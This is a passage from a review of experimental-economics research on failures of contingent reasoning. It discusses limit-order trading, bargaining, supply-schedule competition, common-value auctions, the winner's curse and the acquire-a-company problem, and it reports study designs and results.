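The statistical support for this split is modest. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker report one-sided p-values of 0.022 for the difference from the simultaneous treatment and 0.081 for the difference from the sequential one. The standard errors they give imply about 0.07 for both, or 0.14 in a two-sided test. Each share is also based on little more than a hundred decisions. Average behaviour in the new treatment was similar to that in the simultaneous treatment, and a separate test could not reject the hypothesis that these traders were fully naive. The experiment gives good evidence that the two main treatments differ, but it does not provide a precise estimate of how much each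 cause contributes.

Other evidence on the number of cases is mixed. In the first version of Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's experiment, released in 2015, traders stated their choices for a list of 26 hypothetical prices and neglected the price's information even more, though that experiment also differed in other ways. Aina and colleagues found that considering both cases side by side helped in the task with coloured balls. A limit order may be harder than either task because traders must express their decisions for every possible price as a single number.

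### Effects on later prices and on profits

Traders who neglect the price can also make later prices less informative. In the worked example, the first trader has bought at 130 and the price has risen to 175. A market maker who believes that the second trader is rational too would raise the price to 202 after a second purchase and lower it to 130 after a sale. A naive second trader with a signal of 0.6 sells, so the price returns to 130 even though both traders had good news about the asset.

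Ngangoué and Weizsäcker applied this pricing rule to the trades from the main treatments. The resulting price accounted for 21% of the variation in the asset's value in the simultaneous treatment, where second traders had not seen their own price, and 27% in the sequential treatment, where they had. They also matched second traders with one another to calculate how many could have traded at the same price. This was 86% of the possible maximum in the simultaneous treatment and 78% in the sequential one, which is consistent with the idea that people who ignore what prices reveal disagree more and so trade more. However, the experiment had no third trader, and second traders never actually traded with one another. A market maker who knew that some traders were naive would also set different prices.

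The neglect cost the traders themselves very little. Second traders earned an average of 27.6 points per round in the simultaneous treatment and 30.7 in the sequential one. This difference was not statistically significant and was worth about 24 cents in the one round that was paid. It was small partly because the naive benchmark and the best response seldom differ, and partly because traders who saw the price lost money by overreacting to it. The distribution of profits differed significantly only when private signals were weak. With such signals, the median second trader lost 18 points without seeing the price and gained 21 after seeing it, although average profits were close to zero in both cases.

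Because the traders take the price as given, they cannot get a better one by misstating what they would pay, so strategy cannot explain an order that ignores the information in the price. But the design also limits what the experiment can show about markets. Traders had to buy or sell exactly one unit, so they could not respond to doubt by trading less or not at all, and better reasoners could not profit at their expense or correct the price. Field data are needed to tell whether people who place real limit orders make the same mistake.

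### Bargaining over an asset

In *No trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) have traders set their own prices. A seller owns an asset, and the seller and a buyer each have a private signal between 0 and 100. The asset is worth the same to both, and its value is the average, the lower or the higher of the two signals, depending on the session. The experiment has two strategically equivalent versions. In the sequential version, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses it. In the simultaneous version, the buyer submits a bid without seeing the seller's price, and the asset is sold at that price if the bid is at least as high.

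Rational players should never trade. If they did, there would be a price at which some sellers would sell and some buyers would buy. Consider the asset's value given the highest signal among those sellers and the lowest among those buyers. The buyer with the lowest signal can trade only with sellers whose signals are at or below that highest signal, so buying makes sense only if this value is above the price. The seller with the highest signal can trade only with buyers whose signals are at or above that lowest signal, so selling makes sense only if this value is no higher than the price, which contradicts the buyer's condition.

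Yet people traded between 19% and 35% of the time. The working paper, *No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007), which gives slightly lower figures, breaks them down by version:

| Value of the asset | Trade when the buyer saw the price | Trade when the buyer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the signals | 32% | 27% |
| Lower signal | 24% | 17% |
| Higher signal | 31% | 22% |

Ngangoué and Weizsäcker cite this experiment as further evidence that buyers trade more rationally when they see the price, but in these figures trade was more common, and so further from the prediction, in the sequential version. However, the trade rate is a poor measure of the buyers' reasoning, because sellers asked for too little. Buyers made money on average, and a buyer facing such sellers should sometimes accept.

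When the value is the average of the two signals, a buyer with signal b who infers nothing from the price expects the seller's signal to be 50, and values the asset at 25 + b/2. In the sequential version, the straight line that best separated accepted prices from refused ones was 22.8 + 0.55b, which is almost the same. These buyers could see the price but behaved as if they inferred nothing from it about the seller's signal.

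This result conflicts with the idea that people make good use of an event once they have observed it. The explanation may be that the price was hard to interpret. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker told their traders exactly how the price was set, whereas these buyers had to guess how a stranger had chosen it. The price also revealed less about the seller's signal, since sellers raised it by only about 0.39 points for each extra point of signal, and their signals accounted for about 27% of the variation in their asking prices.

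Sellers also had to consider a hypothetical event, the buyer's acceptance, because their price matters only if the buyer accepts it. Buyers with high signals accept more often, so acceptance suggests that the asset is worth more than the seller thought. In the sequential version with the average value, sellers would have gained 13.9 points per round on average if buyers had accepted every offer, but they actually lost 4.6 points per sale. A seller with signal s could have ruled out any loss by asking for 50 + s/2, the asset's value when the buyer's signal is 100, but most asked for less.

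Sellers lost money in five of the six versions and showed little improvement over 20 rounds, even though everybody played both roles and saw the other person's signal after each round. These sellers resemble the trader whose limit order fills mainly when the asset is bad. But in every version they had to set the price before learning whether the buyer would accept, so there is no sequential treatment to compare their mistakes with.

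### Competition in supply schedules

In the experiment in *Information frictions and market power* (Bayona, Brandts and Vives, 2020), sellers can affect the market price. Three sellers each submit a supply schedule stating how much they will sell at every possible price, and the market price is the one at which total supply meets a fixed demand. Power companies compete this way in wholesale electricity markets. The sellers do not know their own costs and have only a private signal about them.

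If costs are unrelated, the price tells a seller nothing about them. If they are correlated, a high price suggests that the other sellers received signals of high costs, which makes it likely that the seller's own costs are high as well. In equilibrium, a seller offers

quantity = (price − expected cost given the signal and the price) / (d + λ),

where d is the seller's effect on the market price and λ reflects transaction costs. When costs are correlated, the expected cost rises with the price. The gap between the two then widens more slowly, and sellers should add less to their supply as the price rises. Each seller's rivals then respond less to price, which gives the seller more power to raise it. Correlated costs should therefore lead to higher prices and profits without any collusion.

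Bayona and colleagues compared 72 participants whose costs were unrelated with 72 whose costs had a correlation of 0.6. The first group behaved much as the theory predicts. In theory, the second group should have had considerably more market power, but the two groups submitted nearly the same schedules and their market power did not differ significantly. On average, sellers with correlated costs acted as if the price carried no information.

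Bayona and colleagues also sorted individual sellers by the type of behaviour that fitted them best. They classed 46% of those with correlated costs as strategic but naive about the information in the price, 48% as learning from the price but overlooking their own influence on it, and only 5% as following the equilibrium. These shares are uncertain because the first two types would submit similar schedules, but they suggest that only about half of the sellers may have neglected the information in the price.

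In each round, another 24 participants were told the average costs they and their rivals could expect given their private signal, and they could use a simulator to try out schedules. They behaved like the sellers without this help, which Bayona and colleagues take as evidence against a general difficulty with updating probabilities. But the help covered only what the signal implied, so sellers still had to work out what else they could infer about costs from a high price. No version of the experiment let them see the price before choosing how much to sell.

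When private signals were much noisier, sellers with correlated costs had significantly more market power than sellers with unrelated costs, though the increase was far smaller than predicted. Bayona and colleagues suggest that sellers pay more attention to the price when their own signal is less reliable. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's second traders also departed further from the naive benchmark when their signals were weak, but they still did much worse when they could not see the price.

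## Experiments comparing sealed-bid and open auctions

Bidders in some auctions can observe events before they commit to a price, which the sellers with supply schedules could not do. In an open ascending (English) auction, bidders see rivals drop out, and a rival who drops out early probably had a low estimate of the object's value. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction can only imagine what they would learn from winning.

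Bidders in an English auction learn real information by seeing others drop out, so better results there don't by themselves show that bidders in sealed-bid auctions have trouble with hypothetical events. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone bids, is a cleaner test because it makes winning easier to think about without giving careful bidders any new information to use.

### Overbidding in sealed-bid auctions

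*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001), a survey of work by Kagel, Levin and others, describes a design that most of these experiments use or adapt. A computer picks the object's value at random and gives each of n bidders a private signal, which is equally likely to lie anywhere within ε of the value. The highest bidder wins and pays their bid.

The highest signal is too high by an average of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). Except near the ends of the range of possible values, a bidder who wins with the highest signal, s, should therefore expect the object to be worth

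s − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Bidders who bid this amount only break even. To make a profit, bidders in equilibrium bid even lower, almost ε below their signals. Naive bidders treat the signal as the value and bid below it only to make a profit. If all bidders are naive, they bid about 2ε/n below their signals. The table shows how far each kind of bid is below the signal, as a fraction of ε.

| Number of bidders | Naive benchmark | Needed to break even | Equilibrium |
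|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | about 1 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.71 | about 1 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.75 | about 1 |

With more rivals, the winner's signal tends to overestimate the item's value by more, so bidders have to bid further below their signals to avoid a loss. Naive bidders raise their bids instead, because they consider only the stiffer competition.

Beginners in these auctions lose money. Over the first nine auctions, winners lost an average of $2.57, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. Of the winning bids, 82% exceeded the object's average value to a bidder with the highest signal, and 40% of participants went bankrupt.

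The participants in Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment had already taken part in at least one such session. In groups of three or four, winners made an average profit of $4.32, compared with $7.48 in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost an average of $0.54, when they could have made $4.82. They bid higher in the larger groups, as naive bidders would. Their profits in small groups show that they had learned to bid cautiously in those groups, but they did not see that they needed to be more cautious in larger ones.

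Kagel and Levin also announced the lowest signal in some auctions. In theory this raises the seller's revenue. Bidders in equilibrium have already assumed that their own signal is the highest, so the announcement is good news for most of them. Revenue did rise in the small groups, but it fell by $1.79 per auction in the large ones, probably because the winners there had been too optimistic and the announcement corrected them.

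### Ascending auctions add information

An English auction can reveal the lowest signal without anyone announcing it. *Revenue Effects and Information Processing in English Common Value Auctions* (Levin, Kagel and Richard, 1996) compares this format with the sealed-bid auction above. In its version, bidders who drop out cannot return, everyone sees the price at which each one leaves, and the winner pays the price at which the last rival left.

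Suppose three bidders have signals of 90, 100 and 110. In equilibrium, the first leaves when the price reaches 90, which reveals that signal to the other two. Each of them then stays until the price reaches the average of 90 and their own signal. The second bidder leaves at 95, so the third wins and pays 95 for an object worth 100 on average.

According to Kagel and Levin's survey, inexperienced bidders lost money in both sealed-bid and English (open) auctions, but they lost less in the English auctions. The seller's revenue was therefore usually lower in the English auctions, contrary to the theory. With experienced bidders, the English auctions raised more revenue in groups of four, as predicted, but about the same in groups of seven.

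Bidders may have reduced their losses without understanding why winning is bad news. Levin, Kagel and Richard found that bidders acted as if they averaged their own signal with the signals of everyone who had left, a simpler rule that described their behaviour better than the equilibrium did. In the example, this rule also leads the second bidder to leave at 95 and the third to value the object at 100. People who follow it can avoid most of the winner's curse by pooling the available estimates, without considering that the highest one tends to be too high.

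The English auction also requires some hypothetical reasoning. When two bidders remain, each must decide how long to stay without knowing when the other will leave, and the winner learns what that exit reveals only when the auction is over.

Offerman, Romagnoli and Ziegler (2020) point out in *Why are open ascending auctions popular?* that the English auction in this experiment not only revealed exits but also had a different pricing rule from the sealed-bid auction. They compared two ascending auctions with the same pricing rule that differed only in whether bidders could see their rivals leave. Revenue was similar, and the final price was closer to the object's value when exits were hidden. Some bidders with low signals stayed in for a long time, apparently out of spite, which made their exits poor evidence, and the other bidders did not make good use of the information that remained.

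### A falling price makes winning vivid

Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015), in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, compared three strategically equivalent auction formats. In the active-clock auction, the price falls by one point every half second until somebody stops the clock, wins and pays that price. In the silent-clock auction, the price keeps falling until everybody has stopped their own clock, and nobody learns whether they were first until the end. In the sealed-bid auction, participants type in a bid.

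A bidder who is about to stop the active clock knows that no rival has been willing to pay as much. A bidder who plans well would already have assumed this when choosing the price at which to stop, but the active clock makes it hard to overlook.

The 337 participants bid in groups of six for up to 30 rounds. In most sessions, ε was 24 points. The table shows how far below their signals the highest bidders bid, as a fraction of ε, and how the winners fared.

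| | Active clock | Silent clock | Sealed bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below signal, rounds 1–5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Distance below signal, rounds 26–30 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Distance below signal, all rounds | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Winner's average profit in points (ε = 24) | −2.38 | −7.04 | −5.74 |
| Participants bankrupt by the end | 26% | 40% | 38% |

Bidders behaved much the same with a silent clock as with a sealed bid, so the clock itself does not explain the improvement. Suspense does not seem to explain it either, because there was no detectable difference between the three formats in a version with private values, where bidders learn nothing about the object's worth from winning.

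Cohen and Li cite this experiment, together with the one on English auctions, as evidence that observing rivals helps people work out what those rivals know. The active clock is much stronger evidence, because the English auction also gives bidders new facts. But with six bidders, the active clock moved people only about two fifths of the way from their distance in the other formats to the 0.71 needed to break even. By the last five rounds, the difference in bids had disappeared. Levin, Peck and Ivanov attribute this mainly to bankruptcies, which removed more of the reckless bidders from the other two formats.

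### Errors in updating and errors in framing the question

Bidders who realise that they should think about winning still have to work out what it implies about the object's value. With six bidders and an ε of 24, the winner should value the object at about 17 points below their signal, but a bidder who knows to adjust for winning may still subtract only 5. Levin, Peck and Ivanov measured these two skills separately with card puzzles that participants solved before the auctions.

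The Bayesian updating task used two cards, one black on both sides and the other black on one side and white on the other. The computer showed participants a random side of a randomly chosen card, and they stated the probability that the hidden side was black. If the visible side is black, the answer is two thirds, because two of the three black sides belong to the all-black card. About 60% of those who saw black answered one half. A similar puzzle used three cards.

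To test reasoning that requires no updating, the experimenters asked participants how much an expert would pay to see the visible side before guessing the hidden one for a prize of 60 euros. The correct answer is zero, because black is always at least as good a guess as white, and the expert would therefore guess black whatever the visible side showed. More than half of the participants answered 30 euros or more.

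Performance in the probability and valuation puzzles predicted how people bid in the sealed-bid and silent-clock auctions. Among participants who saw a black side in the first puzzle, those who updated in the right direction in both probability puzzles bid 0.29ε further below their signals than the others did. People who made larger errors in the valuation puzzles bid closer to their signals. These relations held after controlling for university admission test scores but were absent in the auctions with private values.

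The measures are rough. Only 9% of those who saw a black side qualified as good updaters, so the estimate of 0.29 depends on very few people. Some participants may have made large errors in the valuation puzzles because they misread the question as being about the expert's total winnings. Still, the results suggest that some sealed bidders never think about the event and others think about it but adjust too little, which are the same two mistakes the trader with the limit order can make.

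### Stating the bad news in the rules

In *The Winner's Curse* (working paper 2015, published 2018), Koch and Penczynski simplified the arithmetic and then removed the need to think about winning. In their original game, two people bid for an object. One receives a signal 3 points above its value and the other a signal 3 points below, but neither knows whose signal is higher. If the object is worth 100, the signals are 103 and 97.

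If both people bid the same distance below their signals, the person with the signal of 103 wins. The object is then always worth 3 less than the winner's signal, so anyone who wins with a bid less than 3 below their signal loses money. The rules allow bids up to 8 points from the signal, and in equilibrium both people bid 8 below.

In the altered game, both people learn the same two possible values, such as 100 and 106. If their bids are less than 6 points apart, chance decides who wins, and the winner always gets the lower value. A player who bids at least 6 points more than the other wins for certain and is equally likely to get either value. These rules reproduce what winning implies in the original game, so players do not have to infer it. Participants also played each game against a computer that they knew would bid exactly its signal in the original game and the average of the two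 values in the altered game. The table shows the share of winners who lost money.

| Opponent | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 61% | 32% |
| Computer with a known rule | 45% | 13% |

The altered rules roughly halved the share of winners who lost money when people played each other, and knowing the opponent's rule also helped. But much of the overbidding remained. In the altered game against another person, the average bid was 4 points below the midpoint of the two values, half as far below as in equilibrium. About a third of participants still made bids that could never do better than a lower bid and sometimes did worse, compared with 72% in the original game.

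The altered game removes the need to imagine winning, but it also replaces private signals with information that both players share, so the two games are not fully equivalent. Koch and Penczynski argue that this did not affect behaviour, partly because the difference between the games also appeared when people played against the computer, which followed a fixed rule. The altered rules also give players the conclusion that a good bidder would draw from winning. The improvement therefore cannot show whether people in the original game failed to think about winning or thought about it and drew the wrong conclusion.

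### Telling bidders whether their bid would win

Moser (2019), in *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, kept the game the same but told bidders whether they were winning or losing before they made a final bid. Two people each had an envelope containing either 0 to 10 or 50 to 60 points. They bid for the contents of both envelopes, and the higher bidder won and paid the other's bid.

Since an envelope contains 30 points on average, a naive bidder with x points bids x + 30. In the symmetric equilibrium, people bid 2x, because a bidder who only just wins must be facing somebody with the same number of points. Naive bidders with few points bid too much. They beat only other bidders with few points, and pay at least 30 for envelopes that together contain at most 20. Naive bidders with many points bid too little and miss profitable purchases.

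Seventy-two people played 15 rounds without feedback and then faced the same 15 problems against a computer that repeated their opponent's earlier bids. In each of these later rounds, 39 of them learned whether their earlier bid had been higher or lower than the opponent's. This information should not change a bid that was already a best response. Raising a bid affects the result only when the opponent's bid lies between the old and new bids, and these extra wins are not profitable on average, even after the bidder learns that the first bid lost. The same argument applies in reverse to lowering a winning bid.

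The news helped most when bidders with little money learned that they had won. Just under half of their new bids were in a sensible range, meaning that they allowed for an opponent who also had little money, compared with 11% in the same situation in the control group, which received no news. Bidders with a lot of money who learned that they had lost did not improve significantly by this measure, though they switched significantly more often from unfavourable to favourable results.

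In other cases, the news did harm. People with little money who learned that their bid was lower were usually right to have lost, yet they raised their bids 83% of the time, often out of the sensible range. Moser suggests that they were disappointed at losing, or that they had to think hypothetically again, because the news made their old bid irrelevant and they didn't know whether a higher one would win. Such raises were common enough to cancel the gains, and average profits did not differ between the two groups.

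An even more direct test would tell people about signals instead of bids. Niederle and Vespa proposed one in 2023 for an auction in which the object is worth the higher of two signals. Participants would bid against a computer that copies their own earlier strategy. The experimenter would say "Your signal is higher than that of the computer" and ask for a bid. The object would then be worth the participant's own signal, so anyone who stopped overbidding must previously have failed to consider that case. Niederle and Vespa knew of no such test at the time. Moser's experiment comes close, but his bidders still had to infer from an opponent's bid how much money the opponent had.

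### Other reasons for bidding too much

In the first part of Moser's experiment, people with little money won at a loss in 17% of rounds, and people with a lot of money missed a profitable win equally often. Naive bidding predicts both mistakes, but enjoyment of winning predicts only the first, because it should make people overbid whatever their signal. Kagel and Levin also credit an earlier experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994) with ruling out enjoyment as the cause of the winner's curse.

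Emotions can still lead people to overbid in some open formats. Offerman and colleagues also ran an auction in which people could raise the price by as much as they liked and the highest bidder provisionally held the object. It produced the highest revenue of their three formats, which they attribute to rash jump bids and to people's reluctance to give up an object they already felt was theirs.

Overbidding could also be a sensible gamble for people who cannot lose more than their starting money. In Kagel and Levin's simulations of their auctions, a balance of $4.50 was enough to make such gambles unprofitable, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. The gamble would also be more attractive in small groups, whereas people overbid more in large ones. Lind and Plott (1991) found similar overbidding when participants had to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands.

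Errors of arithmetic are harder to rule out, as the card puzzles show, but they are not the whole explanation. Levin, Peck and Ivanov describe an experiment by Charness, Levin and Schmeidler in which all bidders saw the same information and had no probabilities to calculate with. Participants still failed to allow for having the highest estimate, and many bid more than their own estimate, which a naive bidder would not do. In the first five rounds of the sealed-bid auctions with six bidders, the highest bids were only 0.05ε below the signal, compared with 0.33ε for the naive benchmark. Failing to think about winning cannot explain why people bid above the naive level.

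*The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022) compared a common-value auction with a strategically equivalent one in which bidders were uncertain about a probability instead of a value. Participants overbid substantially in the first auction but bid in line with equilibrium in the second. Ngangoué and Schotter conclude that, when people compete, the difference comes from how they form their estimates. Someone who never thinks about what winning implies should overbid in both auctions. Failing to consider what winning implies therefore cannot by itself explain the winner's curse, unless people find it easier to consider when the uncertainty is about a probability.

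## Bidding for a company of unknown value

Auction bidders have to think about their rivals' signals and strategies as well as what winning implies, so it is hard to tell which part of their reasoning goes wrong. A buyer who makes a single offer for a company faces a similar problem but has less to think about. The owner knows what the company is worth and sells only if the offer is high enough, so if the owner accepts, the company is probably worth less than the buyer would otherwise think.

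Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*, devised this problem. In the standard version, the company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The buyer knows this but not the actual value. The owner accepts any offer at least as high as the value.

An offer of 60 succeeds 60% of the time. The companies sold at that price are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses an average of 15 per purchase. For any offer B up to 100, the average company sold is worth B/2 to its owner and 0.75B to the buyer, so the buyer loses a quarter of the price on average. The best offer is zero, even though every company is worth more to the buyer than to its owner.

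People typically offer between 50 and 75. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, give a typical justification from earlier experiments: the company is worth 50 on average, and so 75 to the buyer, so an offer of 65 gives both sides a good profit. This reasoning would be correct if the owner knew as little as the buyer. Samuelson and Bazerman call such bargaining naive because it treats the two sides as equally informed.

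### Two possible values

Later experimenters simplified the problem to two possible company values. For example, the company might be equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and again worth 50% more to the buyer.

| Offer | Profit if the company is worth 20 | Profit if it is worth 120 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10 | 0 (no sale) | +5 |
| 70 | −40 | 0 (no sale) | −20 |
| 120 | −90 | +60 | −15 |

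An offer between 20 and 120 buys the same company as an offer of 20 but costs more, so only offers of 20 and 120 are worth considering. Offering 20 gains an average of 5, while offering 120 loses an average of 15.

In Esponda and Vespa's voting problem, participants could ignore every case except a split vote between the computers. The buyer cannot ignore either possible value of the company. An offer of 20 is better if the company is worth 20, and an offer of 120 is better if it is worth 120, so the buyer has to weigh the two cases.

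### Cards instead of a seller

Charness and Levin removed the seller. Participants entered a bid and then picked one of 100 cards shown face down on a computer screen. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise, they paid and received nothing. Most participants played 30 rounds in which the cards had 100 different values and 30 in which they had only two, and they saw the result of each round.

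People still overbid when there was no seller. When the values ran from 20 to 119, the best bid was 40, but more than 80% of bids were higher. When half the cards were worth 20 and half were worth 119, 49% of bids were optimal under brief instructions and 58% under fuller instructions with more examples. The fuller instructions reduced senseless bids, such as those between the two values, from 18% to 8% of all bids. About a third of bids were 119 under either set of instructions.

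One explanation for the winner's curse is that buyers are cursed, meaning that they neglect how other people's actions depend on what those people know. A fully cursed buyer knows how often each offer will succeed but expects to get a company of average value whenever it does. Strictly, this explanation does not apply to the tasks with cards, because they involve no one with private information. But if we treat the computer as a seller, the explanation fits the results with 100 values quite well. With values from 20 to 119, a fully cursed buyer would bid 62.5, and the average bids were 63 with brief instructions and 68 with fuller ones.

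The idea fails when there are only two values. With values of 20 and 120, a fully cursed buyer thinks that any company bought will be worth 105 on average, and therefore expects

profit from offering 20 = ½ × (105 − 20) = 42.5,

profit from offering 120 = 105 − 120 = −15.

This buyer offers 20, as a rational buyer would. The second figure is correct because an offer of 120 always succeeds, so its success carries no information about the company. The error affects only the lower offer, making it look better than it is. A partly cursed buyer would expect to earn between 5 and 42.5 from offering 20, and so would also choose it. Cursed beliefs therefore cannot explain the high bids.

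Cursed beliefs may still matter in other settings. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, Louis (2025) tested the same people in different tasks to separate cursed beliefs from failures of contingent thinking. Many people failed at contingent thinking without holding cursed beliefs, a similar share held cursed beliefs, and only a minority avoided both errors.

Some people might also bid high because they enjoy gambling. To test this, Charness and Levin offered 86 other people a choice between lotteries equivalent to the different bids. About 80% chose the lottery that matched the best bid. With values of 0 and 99, more than 40% of bids in the card task were at the high value, but only 4 of 46 people chose the equivalent lottery. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for values of 20 and 119, where about a third of bids were at the high value and 9 of 40 people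 chose the equivalent lottery.

Charness and Levin conclude that people struggle to reason about future events, whether or not anyone else is involved. But with the lotteries, buyers also didn't have to calculate the profits themselves. Someone who chose badly with the cards and well with the lotteries might have had trouble with hypothetical cases, with the number of cases, or with calculating the profit in each.

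### One uncertain company or two certain ones

A buyer who faces two possible values has twice as many cases to consider as one who knows the value, and also doesn't know which case is real. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) separated these difficulties in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* by using two companies, one of each value, so that buyers still had two cases to consider but both were real.

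In the uncertain treatment, one company is for sale. It is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120, and the buyer names a price. In the certain treatment, two companies are for sale, one worth 20 and the other 120, and the buyer names a single price that applies to both. A buyer who offers 20 gets only the company worth 20, while a buyer who offers 120 gets both and pays 120 for each.

A buyer of two companies would normally have more at stake than a buyer of one, so the experimenters doubled the payoffs in the uncertain treatment. Each price then earns the same on average in both treatments.

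| Price | One uncertain company | Two certain companies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 or 0, with equal chances | 10 |
| 120 | 120 or −180, with equal chances | −30 |

The 371 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and received no feedback. In the first 20 rounds the two values were far apart, and the lower one was the best price for anyone without a strong taste for risk. In the next five rounds the values were close together, such as 52 and 58, and the higher one was the best price. Before doubling, a price of 58 earns 20 or 29 in the uncertain treatment, while a price of 52 earns 26 or nothing, so no attitude to risk can justify the lower price. A person who bids low out of habit will get these rounds wrong.

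Martínez-Marquina and colleagues counted people as choosing well if they named the lower value in each of the last five rounds of the first part and the higher value in all five rounds of the second. Only 19.7% did so with one uncertain company, compared with 41.5% with two certain ones. The researchers call this advantage the "Power of Certainty". They hypothesize that people choose better when every case is real, even with just as many cases to consider.

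The effect looks larger under the strict standard than in individual choices. In the first ten rounds, 42% of prices equalled the lower value in the uncertain treatment and 52% did in the certain one.

A taste for risk does not explain the difference. Participants also chose between lotteries with the same payoffs as the two prices in the uncertain treatment, and about 70% never chose the riskier one. After controlling for these choices, the gap between the treatments was still 24 percentage points. In the five rounds where risk should not matter, 48% of participants with one company always offered the best price, compared with 65% of those with two.

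To measure how much of the difficulty certainty removes, the experimenters gave other participants one company whose value they knew. In the last ten rounds, 62.6% of them always offered exactly that value, 43 points more than the share who chose well when the value was uncertain. Making both companies certain closed 22 points of this gap, or about half.

The participants who started with a known value later attempted one of the two harder problems, and the gap appeared again. 28% chose well with one uncertain company, compared with 47% with two certain ones. Among those who had mastered the known-value problem, the shares were 42% and 65%. By this measure, certainty removed about 40% of the difficulty.

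More than a third of participants failed to bid consistently well even when they knew the company's value. A failure of contingent thinking cannot explain this, because they had only one possible value to consider. They may have been inattentive or confused about the rules, which makes it risky to assume the same percentages would hold in other groups.

Certainty also helped in a different task. Participants saw, for example, six green boxes and four red ones, and coloured 100 tickets green or red. The computer drew one ticket, and the ticket's colour became the participant's guess. In the uncertain version, the computer also drew one box and paid $10 if its colour matched the guess. In the certain version, the guess applied to all ten boxes and earned $1 for each match. The best policy in both versions is to colour every ticket green, but many people colour 60 green and 40 red to match the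 boxes. The share who consistently followed the best policy was about ten percentage points higher in the certain version.

### Certainty is different from revealing an event

In a sequential treatment of the company problem, the buyer would learn which company was for sale and could ignore the other. The certain treatment removes the uncertainty, but the buyer still has to consider both companies and find the one price that works best for the pair.

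Ngangoué and Weizsäcker did the reverse. They showed traders a single candidate price, which removed the extra case but not the uncertainty. In their results, each of the two causes also accounted for about half of the difficulty, but the agreement between the studies may be a coincidence because their estimate was imprecise and the tasks were very different.

The certain and uncertain treatments are also not strategically equivalent. Offering 120 is a gamble when there is one company of uncertain value but a sure loss when there are two companies of known value, so a risk-loving person could sensibly offer it in the first case and refuse to in the second. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues accept that these are different problems. Their comparison therefore does not strictly fit Niederle and Vespa's later definition of a failure of contingent thinking, which requires two presentations of the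 same problem.

Unlike the voting problem, the company problem also doesn't test whether people can extract information from an event. A buyer can find the best price by listing the profit in each case, without asking what the owner's acceptance would reveal. The certain treatment makes this list easier to produce, but it doesn't show whether people would draw the right conclusion from an accepted offer.

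### Advice to the next buyer

Participants in both treatments also wrote advice for a future buyer facing values of 20 and 120. Each future buyer read advice from five people and picked the most helpful. The person who wrote that advice earned the same profit as the buyer.

A complete explanation has to cover four outcomes, one for each combination of value and sensible price. Of those who had faced two companies of known value, 53% mentioned all four in some way, compared with 27% of those who had faced one company of uncertain value. Only three of the 188 people in the uncertain treatment worked out the payoffs from both prices.

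People who mentioned all four outcomes were more likely to have chosen well themselves. In the uncertain treatment, 52% of them had chosen well, compared with 8% of the others. In the certain treatment, the figures were 65% and 16%. Allowing for whether people mentioned all four outcomes reduced the gap between the treatments from 24 points to 12, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

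Martínez-Marquina and colleagues suggest an explanation. With two certain companies, a buyer who considers a price of 120 has to add the loss on one to the profit on the other to find the total. With one uncertain company, the buyer can work out the profit if the company is valuable without considering the loss if it isn't. About 13% of advisers in the uncertain treatment mentioned the large possible gain but not the large possible loss. Most of them had bid high at least some of the time, yet more than 60% turned down the equivalent lottery when they saw both payoffs.

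However, participants gave this advice after 25 rounds of choices. Those who had already solved the problem could explain it more fully, so a full explanation may be a result of choosing well rather than evidence of what caused it.

After reading the advice, 73% of the future buyers with two certain companies chose well, compared with only 24% of those with one uncertain company. Each group had only about 40 people, and the advice about two companies was better on average. Still, more than 95% of the buyers in each group had read at least one message that mentioned all four outcomes. A list of the outcomes was evidently not enough for most people facing an uncertain company. They still had to recognise the good advice and weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

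### More cases or less certainty

A later experiment with 162 students at Ohio State University varied the number of contingencies and the degree of certainty separately. Participants acted as an employer choosing a wage before knowing which of two workers, Ann or Bob, would apply. Each worker would accept any wage at or above a known minimum, so the only sensible wages were the two minimums. Ann had the lower minimum and brought in more revenue.

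In a harder version, the employer has two jobs to fill and sets a wage for each. Either Ann applies for the first job and Bob for the second, or the other way round. The second job raises the number of possible combinations of acceptances and refusals from three to nine. The share of participants who answered all nine questions of a given type correctly fell from 26.5% with one job to 3.5% with two.

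In some questions one wage was dominant, meaning that it was at least as good as the other sensible wages no matter which worker applied. In others one wage was obviously dominant, meaning that its worst result was at least as good as the best result of any alternative. The share of participants who answered every question correctly was 0.9% without a dominant wage, 34.5% with a dominant one, and 50.4% with an obviously dominant one. Adding a redundant state, in which both workers apply and a random draw picks one, made no difference.

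In a separate treatment with 49 of the students, both workers were certain to apply for each job, and the employer earned half the total profit. This clearly reduced mistakes when there were two kinds of job to fill, but had no detectable effect when there was only one, the version closest to the company problem.

The published conclusion that the number of contingencies has the largest effect is open to question. The share of perfect scores differs more between questions with and without a dominant choice than between questions with one job and two. This comparison is not quite fair, because an answer without a dominant choice counted as correct only if it also matched a later choice between lotteries, and people may have changed their minds about risk. The two-job version also required two decisions instead of one, so someone choosing at random among the sensible wages would be right a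 quarter of the time instead of half.

Other evidence suggests that the number of cases matters. Archibald and Wilcox, in *Contingent Processing in Strategic Reasoning*, varied the complexity of the possible sellers in the company problem and found that this changed how often people bid naively. They interpret naive bidding as a simplification that people use when the problem becomes complex enough.

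### Children, teenagers and treasure chests

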